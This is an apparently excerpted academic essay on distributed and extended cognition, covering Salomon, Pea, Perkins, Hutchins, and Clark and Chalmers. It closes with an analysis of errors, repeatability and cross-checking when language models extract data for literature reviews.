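The ranger's tape is a counterexample to the general claim that results depend on the user's effort, because she gets the right diameter no matter how bored she is. Effort matters more when the result depends on the user's decisions, as nearly all of it does with a word processor.

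### Judging the pair or the person

Salomon and colleagues describe two ways of judging the intelligence of a partnership. A systemic judgement is about how well the person and the computer do together, and an analytic judgement is about what each contributed. For example, a hospital judges the partnership systemically when it counts the correct diagnoses its physicians make with an expert system. If it tries to find out whether the physician noticed the decisive symptom or the program prompted for it, it is judging analytically.

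An analytic judgement still concerns work done with the program, so it doesn't show what anyone has learned from the program. A physician might contribute a great deal to every joint diagnosis and learn nothing. Another might contribute little at first but learn a lot by following the program's questions, and so become much better at diagnosing without it.

Salomon and colleagues thought analytic judgement was better suited to education. They also warned that people who contribute very little may lose their skills and their interest in the work.

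### The Reading Partner and the Writing Partner

In *The Computer as a Zone of Proximal Development*, Salomon, Globerson and Guterman (1989) studied seventh graders in Tel Aviv to test whether a program can leave a residue. The title uses Vygotsky's term for what a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help. Salomon and colleagues wanted to know whether children could take over a computer's part in a task, as Vygotsky thought they took over an adult's.

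The pupils read 11 texts over three sessions. One group used a program called the Reading Partner, which presented four principles of reading and showed questions that a good reader might ask, such as "Can I conjure up an image of the story?" Such questions are about the reader's own thinking, or metacognition, and the computer has no correct answer to compare with the pupil's. Another group used a version with questions about the texts' content and implications. A control group used a version with only the texts.

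The 25 pupils who used the Reading Partner reported putting in more mental effort than the others. Afterwards they were far better at reconstructing the kind of guidance the program had given, and their reading comprehension improved more. Their essays also improved more, even though the program had guided only their reading.

The group with ordinary questions makes this a better experiment than a comparison with the texts alone. Those pupils also had to stop and think about questions, so the kind of question seems to have mattered. The pupils' ability to reconstruct the guidance accounted statistically for their improvement, as one would expect if they had internalized the questions. But pupils who tried harder might have both remembered the guidance and read better, so the statistics do not prove that one caused the other.

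In 1991 Zellermayer, Salomon and colleagues tried the same idea with writing. Their Writing Partner was a word processor that gave guidance on planning and composing an essay. Some pupils got the guidance without asking, some got it only when they asked, and some used a word processor without it. The pupils who got it without asking improved most, including when they later wrote without the program. Guidance that pupils had to request helped much less, which fits Perkins's doubts about the fingertip effect.

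*Cultivating metacognitions within a learning environment* (Hicks, 1993), a doctoral thesis whose committee Salomon chaired, tested mindful engagement more directly. Some students wrote with an ordinary word processor and others with a version of the Writing Partner. Hicks told some of the Writing Partner users that they would later tutor others in using it, expecting this to make them pay attention. These students used the program's features more consistently, and their writing without it was also better. Hicks concluded that the program was effective only if something induced students to use it mindfully.

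However, expecting to teach may do more than make people attentive, because it also gives them a reason to practise and makes them partly responsible for how well someone else does. The thesis is good evidence that the same program can leave different residues in people who approach it differently, but weaker evidence that mindfulness caused the difference.

Good teaching can also change what pupils retain from using a program. *The influence of metacognitive instruction of reading and writing* describes an experiment with 136 very able seventh graders, who each had 48 hours of writing lessons. The lessons were either metacognitive or traditional, and pupils used either a writing-skills program called Nvo or a word processor, which made four groups. Pupils who had metacognitive lessons with Nvo improved most and could transfer what they had learned. Less able pupils might have responded differently.

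The Reading Partner and the Writing Partner were designed to leave a residue. They asked questions and left the reading and writing to the pupil. The experiments are therefore evidence that a program can improve what people do without it, but they give little reason to expect this from a program that does the writing itself, as generative AI can.

### Why Salomon would not leave out the individual

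Salomon argued in 1993 that theories of distributed cognition should keep the individual in view, because people can grow through a partnership and bring more to the next one. Suppose two pupils plan an essay together. One thinks of an objection to their argument, and they change the plan to deal with it. The other learns to look for objections and does so when they plan their next essay, which may in turn teach them both something else. Salomon called this process a spiral: people shape a partnership, it changes them, and they return to it as different partners. A researcher who looked only at what the pair did together would see that the second essay went better, but would miss that this was partly because one pupil had learned something from the first.

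Partnerships can also improve for reasons that have little to do with what anyone has learned, as Hutchins argued about the sailors who lost their gyrocompass. Salomon's argument requires only that some improvements start with an individual, and the Reading Partner experiment is evidence that some do.

### Pea's case against the solo thinker

Pea criticises the 1991 article in his chapter of the book that Salomon edited. He argues that intelligence is "accomplished rather than possessed". It appears when people use what is around them to get something done, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it is inside the person. Pea complains that Salomon and colleagues write as if minds were containers, with abilities "in" them and residues that people carry away from a computer. He calls the independent thinker they want schools to produce "a theoretician's fantasy".

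Much of Pea's case is more practical. Schools already let pupils use pencils so that they have less to remember, so anyone who objects to tools on principle should also make pupils do mathematics aloud and reinvent units of measurement. Outside school, people rely on colleagues, notes and instruments all the time. He thinks that by taking these away, schools make far too many people look "dumb" and fail to teach them how to use help well.

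Pea also worries about who gets to do interesting work. A pupil who must master every calculation by hand before trying a real problem may never reach one. With a tool, the same pupil could start now, although perhaps with a poorer understanding of what the tool was doing. Pea treats this as a trade-off between access and understanding, and wants people to settle it subject by subject, both by using evidence about what works and by deciding what education is for.

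Pea objects that analytic judgement treats a task as a fixed amount of mental work, so that any work the computer does is taken away from the person. But a tool may free people to try something they would never otherwise have attempted. A pupil who designs a program to do a tedious job will contribute very little while it runs, but only because the pupil did the thinking beforehand. Pea wants schools to teach this kind of design, so that pupils invent aids to thinking as well as using other people's. He says it is "wildly wrong" to read him as wanting all thinking to be distributed.

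The pencil argument shows that hardly any test is completely unaided. Anyone who claims an effect of a technology should therefore say which tool they took away and which ones remained available. The comparison is then clear, whatever one thinks intelligence is. If a pupil does long division on paper after a year with a calculator, Pea could describe the pupil and paper as a different system, but that description wouldn't change how many answers the pupil got right.

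### Where the knowledge is and who decides

Perkins shares Pea's interest in the person-plus but is more willing to say what should stay in the person's head. He starts by proposing that if someone can easily find and use a piece of knowledge, it does not matter in itself whether the knowledge is in their memory or their notebook. He calls this the equivalent access hypothesis.

Perkins judges access by four criteria. The system must contain the relevant knowledge, in a form that people can use. People must be able to find that knowledge when they need it, and they must have somewhere to put the pieces together. A sheet of paper is often better for this than memory, because people can hold only a few things in mind at once.

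Perkins makes an exception for higher-order knowledge, which is knowledge of how people in a field solve problems, justify claims and investigate things. A historian can look up the date of a treaty, but one who had to look up the idea that a witness may be biased would probably never do it, because nothing would prompt the search. Perkins argues that people should carry this kind of knowledge with them because they use it almost continuously, in settings as different as meetings and washing the dishes. It also changes slowly and takes up little space compared with the facts of a subject.

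His example of what happens without it is the Geometric Supposer, a program he admired. Pupils can use the program to draw a triangle, measure its parts and repeat the same construction on other triangles to see whether a pattern holds. This is an excellent way to explore geometry, but the program contains no knowledge of how to conduct such an inquiry. Many pupils did not see the opportunity, and many teachers did not know how to lead them to it. Perkins was happy with the program as it was and thought the lessons around it should supply the missing knowledge.

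Perkins also considers who makes the decisions, a role he calls the executive function. People are often wise to hand over part of this role. Anyone assembling a new stereo should follow the instructions if they are clear, and people with conflicting interests sign contracts so that they don't have to rely on each other's judgement later. A museum visitor may get a better tour by following the audio guide than by wandering.

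Perkins sees a problem when learners give up control and never get it back. Schools choose almost every problem that pupils solve, and people are then puzzled when former pupils fail to notice chances to use what they learned. Perkins thinks these pupils never learned to choose problems, so the usual diagnosis, that their learning did not transfer, is not quite right. As a better model, he describes a study by Idit Harel in which children wrote simple software to teach fractions. The children had a good deal of freedom, with notebooks and discussions to keep them on track, and they improved greatly at both programming and fractions.

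If Perkins is right, an ordinary test without the tool will miss some of the tool's effects. An examiner who sets a problem without the computer can find out whether the pupil can solve it. The examiner needs a different test to find out whether the pupil would have noticed the problem or known when to distrust the computer.

### Salomon's reply

Salomon and colleagues conceded in 1991 that the question of residues "might be moot" once intelligent tools were available everywhere. They thought it still mattered how people managed without such tools, because the tools were not yet everywhere and because they expected people to keep running into problems that required an independent mind. The first reason was bound to weaken as computers spread, but the second was not.

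In his own chapter, Salomon built on the argument from new problems. He wrote that the world is changing fast, so the ability to handle new situations is one of the most important things students can get from education. He therefore wanted schools to teach more than skill at offloading.

He fairly calls this starting point an article of belief, since he offers no evidence there that people with strong unaided skills cope better with new situations than people who are good at finding and using help. Pea could agree that the world is changing but conclude that students should spend more time learning to design new tools. An experiment could compare the two kinds of preparation by giving people an unfamiliar problem that their usual tools handle badly.

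Pea and Salomon disagree less than some of Pea's language suggests. Writing about media and learning in 1994, Kozma cited both of them, along with Perkins, for the idea that learning is an interaction between a learner's own resources and those of the environment. But Pea and Salomon would still react differently to a pupil who does excellent work with a tool and poor work without it. Pea would ask whether the pupil will ever have to work without the tool, while Salomon would think the school still had something to teach.

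### When the task itself changes

Effects with a technology and effects of it are easiest to measure when the task stays the same. Salomon and Perkins's *Do Technologies Make Us Smarter?* (2005) adds a third category, effects through technology, for cases where a technology reorganises the activity and changes what counts as being good at it. The paper still uses the word "amplification", which Hutchins rejected, but the third category is close to his view that tools give people a different task.

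A pocket calculator can have both kinds of effect. A pupil dividing 8,772 by 43 on paper can easily leave out the zero and get 24, but with a calculator the pupil gets 204 in a few seconds. That is an effect with the calculator. After a year of using it, the pupil may be slower at long division on paper than similar pupils who have not used one. Or the pupil may have become better at estimating, and so notice that 24 must be wrong because 8,800 ÷ 44 is 200. Either change would be an effect of the calculator.

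Schools may also change what they teach because calculators exist. Pea describes how the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics in the United States did this in its 1989 standards. The council assumed that the youngest pupils would all have calculators. It reduced the time for long division and fractions on paper, and gave more attention to estimation, the meaning of operations and the choice of method. For older pupils, it recommended less graphing by hand and added new topics in statistics and probability. This changed what it meant to be good at mathematics, which is an effect through the calculator and other computer tools.

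This kind of effect is hard to measure by giving the same test before and after, because people may no longer agree on what the test should contain. Pupils taught under the new standards might do worse than their predecessors at long division but better at estimation, and someone would have to decide which skill mattered more.

The new activity still requires some skills that the calculator does not provide. A pupil who leaves off the last digit of 8,772 will see about 20.4 on the screen, and will notice the mistake only if they expected an answer near 200.

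## Does the system think, or only the people in it?

Writers on distributed cognition often treat three different claims as one, though each needs its own argument. When a pupil divides 8,772 by 43 on a calculator, a researcher might claim that the pupil and the calculator can be studied together, because neither alone explains how the answer came about. A stronger claim is that the pair has an ability the pupil lacks. A philosopher might make a third claim, that the calculator was part of the pupil's mind while the pupil was using it.

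Hutchins has to claim that a cockpit is a useful unit to study. He also has to claim that it has cognitive properties of its own, because he says that the cockpit remembers its speeds. Neither claim requires a speed bug to be part of a pilot's mind, which is a further claim that belongs to the extended mind thesis.

A much weaker position than Hutchins's is also possible. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* describes a study of a London Underground control room, where two staff constantly watched each other out of the corner of their eyes and acted in ways that let the other see what they were doing. A psychologist who wants to know how people manage this has to study the room, but can still hold that all the thinking happens in the two people's heads. The philosopher Robert Rupert defends this position, which he calls embedded cognition.

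### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these times, found that players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit, as well as to place it.

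Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly count as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work outside the skull, and we can't dismiss it for being outside, because whether the skull matters is the point in dispute. Their conclusion, known as the parity principle, is that if part of the world does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

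Clark and Chalmers then turn from processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. We explain Inga's walk by saying that she wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street. She held that belief even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think the same explanation fits Otto. They see no gain in saying instead that he only believed the address was in his notebook, because every explanation of what he does would then need the same extra step.

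Clark and Chalmers don't think that everything a person consults becomes part of their mind. In their example, Otto's notebook counts because he rarely acts without checking it, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what he reads there. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it earlier, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. In 1998 they expected the Internet to fail several of these conditions for most people, but thought that a husband or wife with a better memory might meet them.

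Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources. He thinks recognising this should change how people see AI's threats and promises. But this general tendency does not settle whether a particular chatbot is part of a particular person's mind, and the conditions from 1998 give a mixed answer. Someone who keeps an AI assistant open all day meets the conditions of constant use and easy access. If they dictate a list of birthdays and the software saves it, the list is much like Otto's notebook. A newly generated answer is different because the user has never seen it before, let alone accepted it.

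Under the condition of automatic acceptance, a user who believes every answer the AI gives comes closer to having an extended mind than a user who checks each one, because the second user is treating the AI as an outside adviser. Saying that an AI has become part of someone's mind therefore doesn't imply that they use it well.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a new category for such cases, "midtended" cognition, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and the extension of thinking into outside resources. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* instead uses distributed cognition, which lets a researcher ask how a student and an AI divide a task without first deciding whose mind the AI belongs to.

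### The coupling objection

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Two things are coupled, in this sense, when they are connected so that one affects what the other does. A nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls, but it is not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of inferring that a notebook is part of a person's mind from the fact that it is coupled to the person. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy.

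They say that avoiding it requires a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive. They admit that psychology has no established account, but propose one with two parts.

Part of Adams and Aizawa's argument is that cognitive processes must involve "non-derived content", which is meaning that does not come from a convention. The word "dog" means what it does because English speakers use it that way, but nobody can give a pattern of brain activity its meaning by such an agreement. The words in Otto's notebook have only conventional meaning.

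The other part concerns causes. Psychologists have found laws of perception and memory that hold for processes in the brain. Adams and Aizawa see no reason to expect a single set of laws to cover brains together with string, rocks and DVD players. They base this judgement on the evidence so far and accept that new evidence could overturn it.

Some of their evidence is now out of date. To show that brains and electronic devices process information differently, they pointed out that a brain can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while devices such as phones and personal computers cannot. Computers now do all three. They may still do them differently from the brain, but anyone who thinks so now has to compare the processes rather than point to these abilities.

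Clark replies, in a piece printed after their chapter, that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, yet nobody concludes that it has no part in the monkey's thinking. Likewise, the notebook only has to belong to a system that thinks. To deal with conventional meaning, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen and can read them later. These pages have the same conventional meaning as Otto's notes, but we would surely count them as part of a Martian's memory.

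This answers the pencil example, but Clark still has to explain which connections make something part of a mind, since he agrees that many do not. His answer is the conditions that Otto meets. A critic can agree that Otto meets them all and still say that he is just a man who uses his notebook very reliably.

At that point both sides predict that Otto will walk to 53rd Street and that he would be lost without his notebook. The requirement of non-derived content affects only whether we should call the notebook's role cognitive. That can still matter outside psychology. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

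The point about causes does affect predictions, because memory and notes fail in different ways. A person may forget something within an afternoon, while written notes last longer but can all be lost at once. A researcher who calls both "memory" and expects them to fail in the same way will look for the wrong mistakes.

### Does the objection reach the ship?

Hutchins did not argue that a speed bug remembers because it is coupled to a pilot, so the coupling objection does not apply to him. He still faces the demand for a mark of the cognitive, a criterion that separates cognitive processes from other processes, because if a cockpit remembers by keeping a record and using it later, so does a parking meter. Blomberg says that Adams and Aizawa accept that Hutchins's teams compute, and that they would describe his subject as naturally occurring computation.

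Blomberg finds four claims in Hutchins's work: that fieldwork can give psychologists a better idea of what minds do, that teams with their tools are computational systems which cognitive science should study, that a person's thinking can extend beyond the skin, and that a team with its tools can have a form of agency, along with its own memory, perception and reasoning. The third claim is the extended mind thesis, but Blomberg argues that it gives little support to Hutchins's claims about teams. Even if one sailor's thinking extends to the telescope, it doesn't follow that the whole team is a cognitive system.

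Hutchins's rule places a boundary wherever little information crosses. Applied strictly, it would put one in the middle of the navigation team, so it does not show that the team is a single system. Blomberg points out that very little information crosses the telephone line between the bearing-takers and the chart table. Each bearing-taker sends only one or two bearings every few minutes, and a bearing in whole degrees is one of 360 numbers, so nine yes-or-no answers are enough to convey it.

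Bateson's version, that the boundary should leave nothing impossible to explain, works better. Nobody can explain the pencil lines on the chart without the bearings, so the people who take the bearings belong in the study. But this only justifies the choice of what to study, and a study can include things that do not think.

Blomberg concludes that Hutchins has to defend the claim about agency, which many people will find strange. Hutchins does write as if he accepts it, saying that the navigation team perceives, detects errors, reflects on itself and can show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He also argues that a word like "remembering" is not just a metaphor in such cases. Critics reply that the members of the team and the messages between them explain everything the team does. They argue that the plotter knows where the ship is, and that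 saying the team knows it too adds nothing.

Blomberg tentatively suggests a reply Hutchins could make. Psychologists explain much of what a person does by brain states the person is unaware of. If a team also contained representations that affected its behaviour but that no member had in mind, an explanation based on the members would probably be incomplete, and treating the team as an agent might be somewhat useful. But this test may be too easy to pass. A queue at a counter passes it, since nobody in line needs to know the whole order, and few people would call a queue an agent.

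Confirmation bias is a more useful example because researchers could test for it. They could give misleading evidence to sailors working alone and to sailors working as a team, and see who holds on to a wrong position longer. If the team does, a captain would want to know that about the team, whatever we call it. Rupert could still explain the result by what the sailors told each other, but he would have to trace the messages through the team, as Hutchins does.

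Some defenders would rather change the meaning of "cognitive". The philosopher Ronald Giere calls the navigation team a cognitive system because it produces knowledge, but he holds that only people know things. Blomberg accepts such a change in principle, but notes that critics could call it arbitrary, and redundant because social scientists already have ways to study organisations. He sees no problem for designers who just want to follow information through a workplace.

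### People have motives

A different objection comes from activity theory, a school of psychology that builds on Vygotsky's work. Activity theorists describe what people do at three levels. An activity has a motive, the actions that make it up have goals, and the operations that carry out each action depend on conditions. A sailor may serve on a ship to support a family, take a bearing to help fix the ship's position, and turn the telescope more slowly when the deck is rolling. Only people have motives, so activity theorists put a person at the centre of every analysis.

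In *Concepts of Cognition and Consciousness*, Nardi compared activity theory with distributed cognition and two other traditions. Fjeld and colleagues later drew on her work to object that distributed cognition puts people and things on the same level, and so ignores motive, emotion and consciousness. They said it also ignores computers' special ability to execute programs precisely and predictably.

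In *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, Halverson (2002) defends Hutchins, her former teacher, with an analysis of one telephone call. A caller, such as a mortgage lender, rings a company's personnel hotline to check whether a person works there. Joan, who answers, asks for the person's name and social security number and types them into a record of the call. The staff database is on a shared terminal about three metres away, so she copies the number onto paper, disconnects her headset and walks over.

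Halverson follows the number from the caller's voice through the telephone, Joan's memory, the call record and the paper, and describes each step in the same terms. The analysis shows how many different memories the company uses to answer a simple question. It also suggests improvements, such as linking the company's two computer systems so that Joan would not need the paper or the walk.

Halverson says that describing people and artefacts in the same terms does not deny anyone's humanity. The method leaves out emotions that stay in Joan's head, but can include those that show in what she does. It also has an advantage when a machine takes over the whole call, because activity theorists start from a human subject and so find an automated task hard to analyse.

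This is a good defence of using common terms to follow the number, but it is less convincing when the analyst has to explain a choice. Suppose Joan's manager judges her by how many calls she takes, and she stops filling in the call record to save time. An analyst could see that the record was missing, but would need to know what Joan wanted to explain why she stopped or predict what would make her start again. Joan's capacity for feeling matters a great deal to how the company should treat her, but it may make no difference to an account of where the number went.

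### The case for treating people and tools alike

In *Why all CSL is CL*, Shaffer and Clinton think that theorists of distributed cognition have treated people as too special. They borrow an example from Latour, in which a shepherd puts up a fence. The fence keeps the sheep together as the shepherd intended, but in its own way, and the shepherd can go and read a book. Latour concludes that people and objects share in an action, and that neither is its sole source.

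Shaffer and Clinton believe that computers make this view harder to reject. Writing stores the results of thinking, but a computer can also carry out some of the steps with nobody present. Their example is *Full Spectrum Warrior*, a video game based on a US Army training simulation, in which the player commands two squads of soldiers. The program contains the formations in which the soldiers move, and the player has to learn when and where to use them, so the military skill is divided between the program and the player.

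They offer their theory as a thought experiment and draw far-reaching conclusions from it. They say that using a calculator to add 2 and 2 does not sacrifice the ability to add, because the pupil and the calculator together still have it. In their view, the pupil instead gives up the understanding that would come from using the calculator on a problem too hard for pencil and paper. They conclude that schools should ask what pupils can achieve with new tools and stop treating traditional skills such as algebra as valuable in themselves.

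The program shapes what happens in the game, and a researcher who watched only the player would miss half of it. But the player and the program can contribute equally to an event and still differ in other ways. The player may learn something and use it in the next game or a quite different job, which is why Salomon wanted to keep the individual in the analysis. The calculator example has the same weakness. A theory that attributes the ability to add only to the pupil and calculator together cannot distinguish a pupil who can add without the calculator from one who can't.

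### From extended minds to cultural ecosystems

Clark does not go as far as Shaffer and Clinton. In a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, he says that cognition "is organism centered even when it is not organism bound". On his account, the brain remains the core of the system, and the notebook is a tool it uses.

In *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, Hutchins (2011) responded to an image that Clark had taken from Richard Dawkins, who had asked fellow biologists to imagine bodies becoming transparent, so that they saw only genes copying themselves. Hutchins wanted a similar "mental flip" in the study of thinking. According to Kiverstein and Newsome (2012), in *Socially distributed cognitive agency*, he wanted people to see cultural practices as an important source of the constraints that organise thought.

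Hutchins develops this idea in his 2013 paper, where he describes the extended mind as the kind of cognition that crosses the usual boundary of the organism. The extended mind view also assumes that the organism is the centre of the system, whereas distributed cognition allows a system to have one centre, several or none. He proposes looking beyond the tools around one person to the "cultural-cognitive ecosystem", the network of practices, artefacts and institutions in which such combinations of people and tools arise.

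A queue, for example, requires people willing to line up, a place where someone provides the service, and a learned ability to see a row of bodies as an order. Each of these makes sense only because of the others. People use much the same ability to read a page, a clock or a number line, since they follow a path through a set of objects or marks. They also use it to see a constellation. Hutchins does not consider seeing a constellation a good example of extended cognition, but it still depends on a practice people learn from their culture.

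Otto depends on this ecosystem too. His notebook helps him only because he can read and because New York numbers many of its streets. Hutchins observes that getting from page 48 of a book to page 53 takes some of the same skills as getting from 48th Street to 53rd. Clark and Chalmers take the pairing of Otto and his notebook as their starting point, while Hutchins wants to know what made it possible.

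Hutchins's group also tracked the eyes of two pilots in a Boeing 787 simulator as they entered their route into the flight computer. The first officer, reading a chart, said that they would go to Battle Ground after a point called Helens. His eyes moved along the printed route while the captain looked at the blank space on the computer display where the next point belonged. The remark coordinated the pilots' attention, although they were looking at different things. It is hard to say whose brain was at the centre of this episode, which lasted only a few seconds.

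The move to ecosystems avoids the coupling objection, because Hutchins no longer needs to say that the chart is part of a pilot's mind. It also partly answers Latour's complaint about the harbour, since the people who drew the charts and put up the landmarks belong to the ecosystem. But it does not provide a mark of the cognitive, and it creates a new difficulty. Kaptelinin and Nardi, whom Blomberg cites, argue that distributed cognition suits highly structured systems with an overall goal, because in other systems it is hard to interpret what happens as problem solving. A navigation team has to find the ship's position, but the practice of reading from left to right has no comparable task.

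Hutchins calls his proposals conjectures and hopes that others will turn them into testable hypotheses. He suggests that cultural practices make experience more predictable, that people's surroundings limit what they can learn, and that a practice lasts longer when other practices support it. The last could be tested in schools. If it is right, handwriting should decline faster where pupils take exams on computers than where they write them by hand, even if both groups type the same amount at home.

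## How does generative AI differ from a chart or an instrument?

Suppose a researcher has 40 papers on studies of a reading programme for children. She asks a large language model to turn them into a table with a row for each paper and six columns: the number of children, their ages, the control group, the test, the result and the length of the programme. She checks every cell for eight of the papers, corrects the mistakes she finds and counts the results. Then she writes that 27 of the 40 studies found an improvement.

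Hutchins followed a landing speed from a printed card to a marker on a dial, and we can follow a number through this task in the same way. The researcher wants the number of children who finished the programme, which one of the papers reports as 96 of the 120 who started.

| Representational state | Who or what produces it | How someone could catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Forty papers in a folder | The researcher, usually with a search engine | Compare the folder with a second search |
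| The text of each paper | Software that converts the file | Look for missing pages and scrambled tables |
| The request, with a definition of each column | The researcher | Try it on a few papers first |
| Tokens in the context window, and the calculations on them | The software and the model | The researcher cannot see this step |
| A quotation to support the number, if she asked for one | The model | Search for the quotation in the paper |
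| "96" or "120" in a cell | The model | Compare the cell with the paper |
| The corrected table | The researcher | Ask a colleague to check other rows |
| "27 of 40" | The researcher or a spreadsheet | Count again |
| The written conclusion | The researcher | Compare it with the table and the papers |

An error in the number can arise before the model runs. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes how Bayer and Roche used language models to extract data from old study reports. Some answers were wrong because the software had left out the title page, which gave the name and location of the test facility. Others were wrong because the instructions did not specify how much detail to give. The curators could tell these problems apart because the software returned each value with its page number and the exact passage it came from.

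Without such help, the researcher could easily miss a 120 that should have been 96, and a total of 27 looks the same whether or not two of the 27 are mistakes. Hutchins's navigators could spot a bad bearing more easily because it produced a large triangle on the chart. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using generative AI in literature reviews, warns that a wrong number can distort an analysis that combines many studies without anyone noticing. It recommends asking for a quotation or page reference with every value.

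How much the researcher gains by checking eight papers depends on how the errors are spread. If 12 of the 240 cells are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, she will probably find two or three and miss the rest. A mistake that recurs down a column is much easier to find. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), researchers had a language model draft records of published papers, then checked 372 values in 31 of the records. They found 19 wrong values, all in one column, where the software had entered "mixed" by default. Anyone who checked five of those records at random would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of finding the mistake, and could then have checked the whole column.

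To check a cell that reads "not reported", someone has to search the whole paper, because no quotation from it can prove that the information is missing.

### The speed card and the language model

The speed card and the model both store the results of earlier work. A pilot can look up a speed on the card, but the regularities a model learns in training are spread over billions of numbers, with no entries to look up. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) describes language models as a form of information retrieval and synthesis.

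These regularities allow a model to classify children who "continued with their normal lessons" as a control group even if the paper never uses the term. But they may also lead the model to give an answer that fits most papers when a paper is unusual. The limits of the card are easier to see, because a pilot whose aircraft is heavier than any card covers will find no card for it, while a model will usually generate some answer.

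The text in the context window is the closest equivalent to the speed bug. Adorni and Grosso (2026), in *Natural Language Programming*, treat prompts and conversations as a temporary working memory outside the head, which can hold goals, constraints and partial results. A speed bug stays where the pilot put it, but in a long conversation the software may summarise or drop earlier messages, so they describe this memory as reconstructed and not simply stored. If the researcher explained at the start that she wanted only the children who finished, and a summary shortened this to "number of children", later rows could follow a different rule from earlier ones. She can avoid this by repeating the definition in every request.

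The intermediate states are also harder to see than those in the cockpit. Nobody using a language model can follow its calculations, but users can ask for a written record of the evidence. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system for peer review that keeps such a record and cites it in its reviews. Two people audited 120 points from its reviews of 30 papers. The record supported 98.3 per cent of the points, but only 87.2 per cent of the entries they checked were faithful to the paper. Some entries gave a number from the wrong row or column, most often where the paper's table had complicated headings. Comparing the reviews with the record would not have revealed these mistakes, just as comparing the speed bugs with the card would not reveal that the pilot had picked the wrong card.

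The card for 122,000 pounds gives the same speeds every time. To test whether language models were as repeatable, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, had three models extract data from the same 36 medical studies on three occasions. Consistency ranged from 76 to 91 per cent for background facts, such as study design, but only from 45 to 66 per cent for outcomes, such as deaths. The models dated from 2024, and Oami and colleagues did not control the model version or the randomness of the replies, so current systems may be much more consistent.

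A repeatable answer can still be wrong. On outcomes, Gemini 1.5 Pro was consistent 57 per cent of the time but free of errors only 28 per cent, so it must have repeated many of its mistakes.

The card also carries only what someone printed on it, while a model generates what it puts in a cell. The same process that correctly copies "96" from a paper could also produce a number that appears nowhere in it. Fabricated values were fairly uncommon in the tests by Oami and colleagues, where 91 per cent of the errors were missing or incorrect values.

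Composition matters more when filling in a column requires judgement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, four models extracted 22 kinds of information from 91 papers. They matched the experts' answers about 90 per cent of the time on simple categories, but only 3 to 16 per cent on items that required clinical judgement or information from several parts of a paper. These results look worse than they were because only exact matches counted. All four models scored zero on one item because their answers were in a different form from the experts'.

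*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found much better results on papers about microbes and cancer. The models' long answers overlapped with the experts' answers about as much as the experts' overlapped with one another, and the models rated the strength of evidence much as the experts did. GPT-5, one of the models tested, scored the overlap without knowing which model had written each answer. But the models missed some errors that people had found in the papers, including two incorrect Venn diagrams.

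Models can therefore compose judgements well, but these are harder to check than copied numbers. The researcher can look for 96 in the paper, but if the cell reads "moderate evidence", she has to assess the evidence herself because the paper won't contain those words.

### When one model checks another

The researcher could have a second model check the first one's table, much as one pilot checks the other's speed bugs. This helps only to the extent that the second model catches errors the first one misses.

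Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10 per cent of whatever got past the first, so only 1 per cent of errors slip through. In general, if each checker misses a proportion p of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses,

proportion missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

The correlation r is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the share of errors that both miss is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent. With r = 1 it is 10 per cent, and the second checker catches none of the errors that the first misses. Of every ten errors that the first checker misses, an independent second checker catches nine, while one with a correlation of 0.5 catches only four or five.

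*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from which r can be roughly estimated for two real models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted the same 384 items from eight papers on knee surgery in children, and the researchers compared the results with answers that people had agreed on. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 items and Gemini on 21. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only one or two items. Both were wrong on 15, which gives a correlation of about 0.63. Gemini was wrong on 60 per cent of the items that GPT-5.2 got wrong, compared with about 5 per cent of all items.

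The figures are a good reason not to assume that models from different companies make independent errors, but they don't directly measure how well one model would check the other. The two models extracted the data separately, and where both were wrong they may have given different answers, which a comparison would reveal. Some of the shared errors may also come from unclear papers or mistakes in the human answers.

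Vivekanantha and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that at least one model was fully correct on 95 per cent of the items, but their detailed counts add up to 339 of 384, or 88 per cent. Either way, a researcher who doesn't already know the answer still has to work out which model to believe.

Even so, using two different models can help. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that single models were about 80 per cent accurate at extracting data, while the values that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed on were 94 per cent accurate. These models are old, but the method still makes sense. The researcher can spend her time on the disagreements, as long as she remembers that some of the agreed values will also be wrong.

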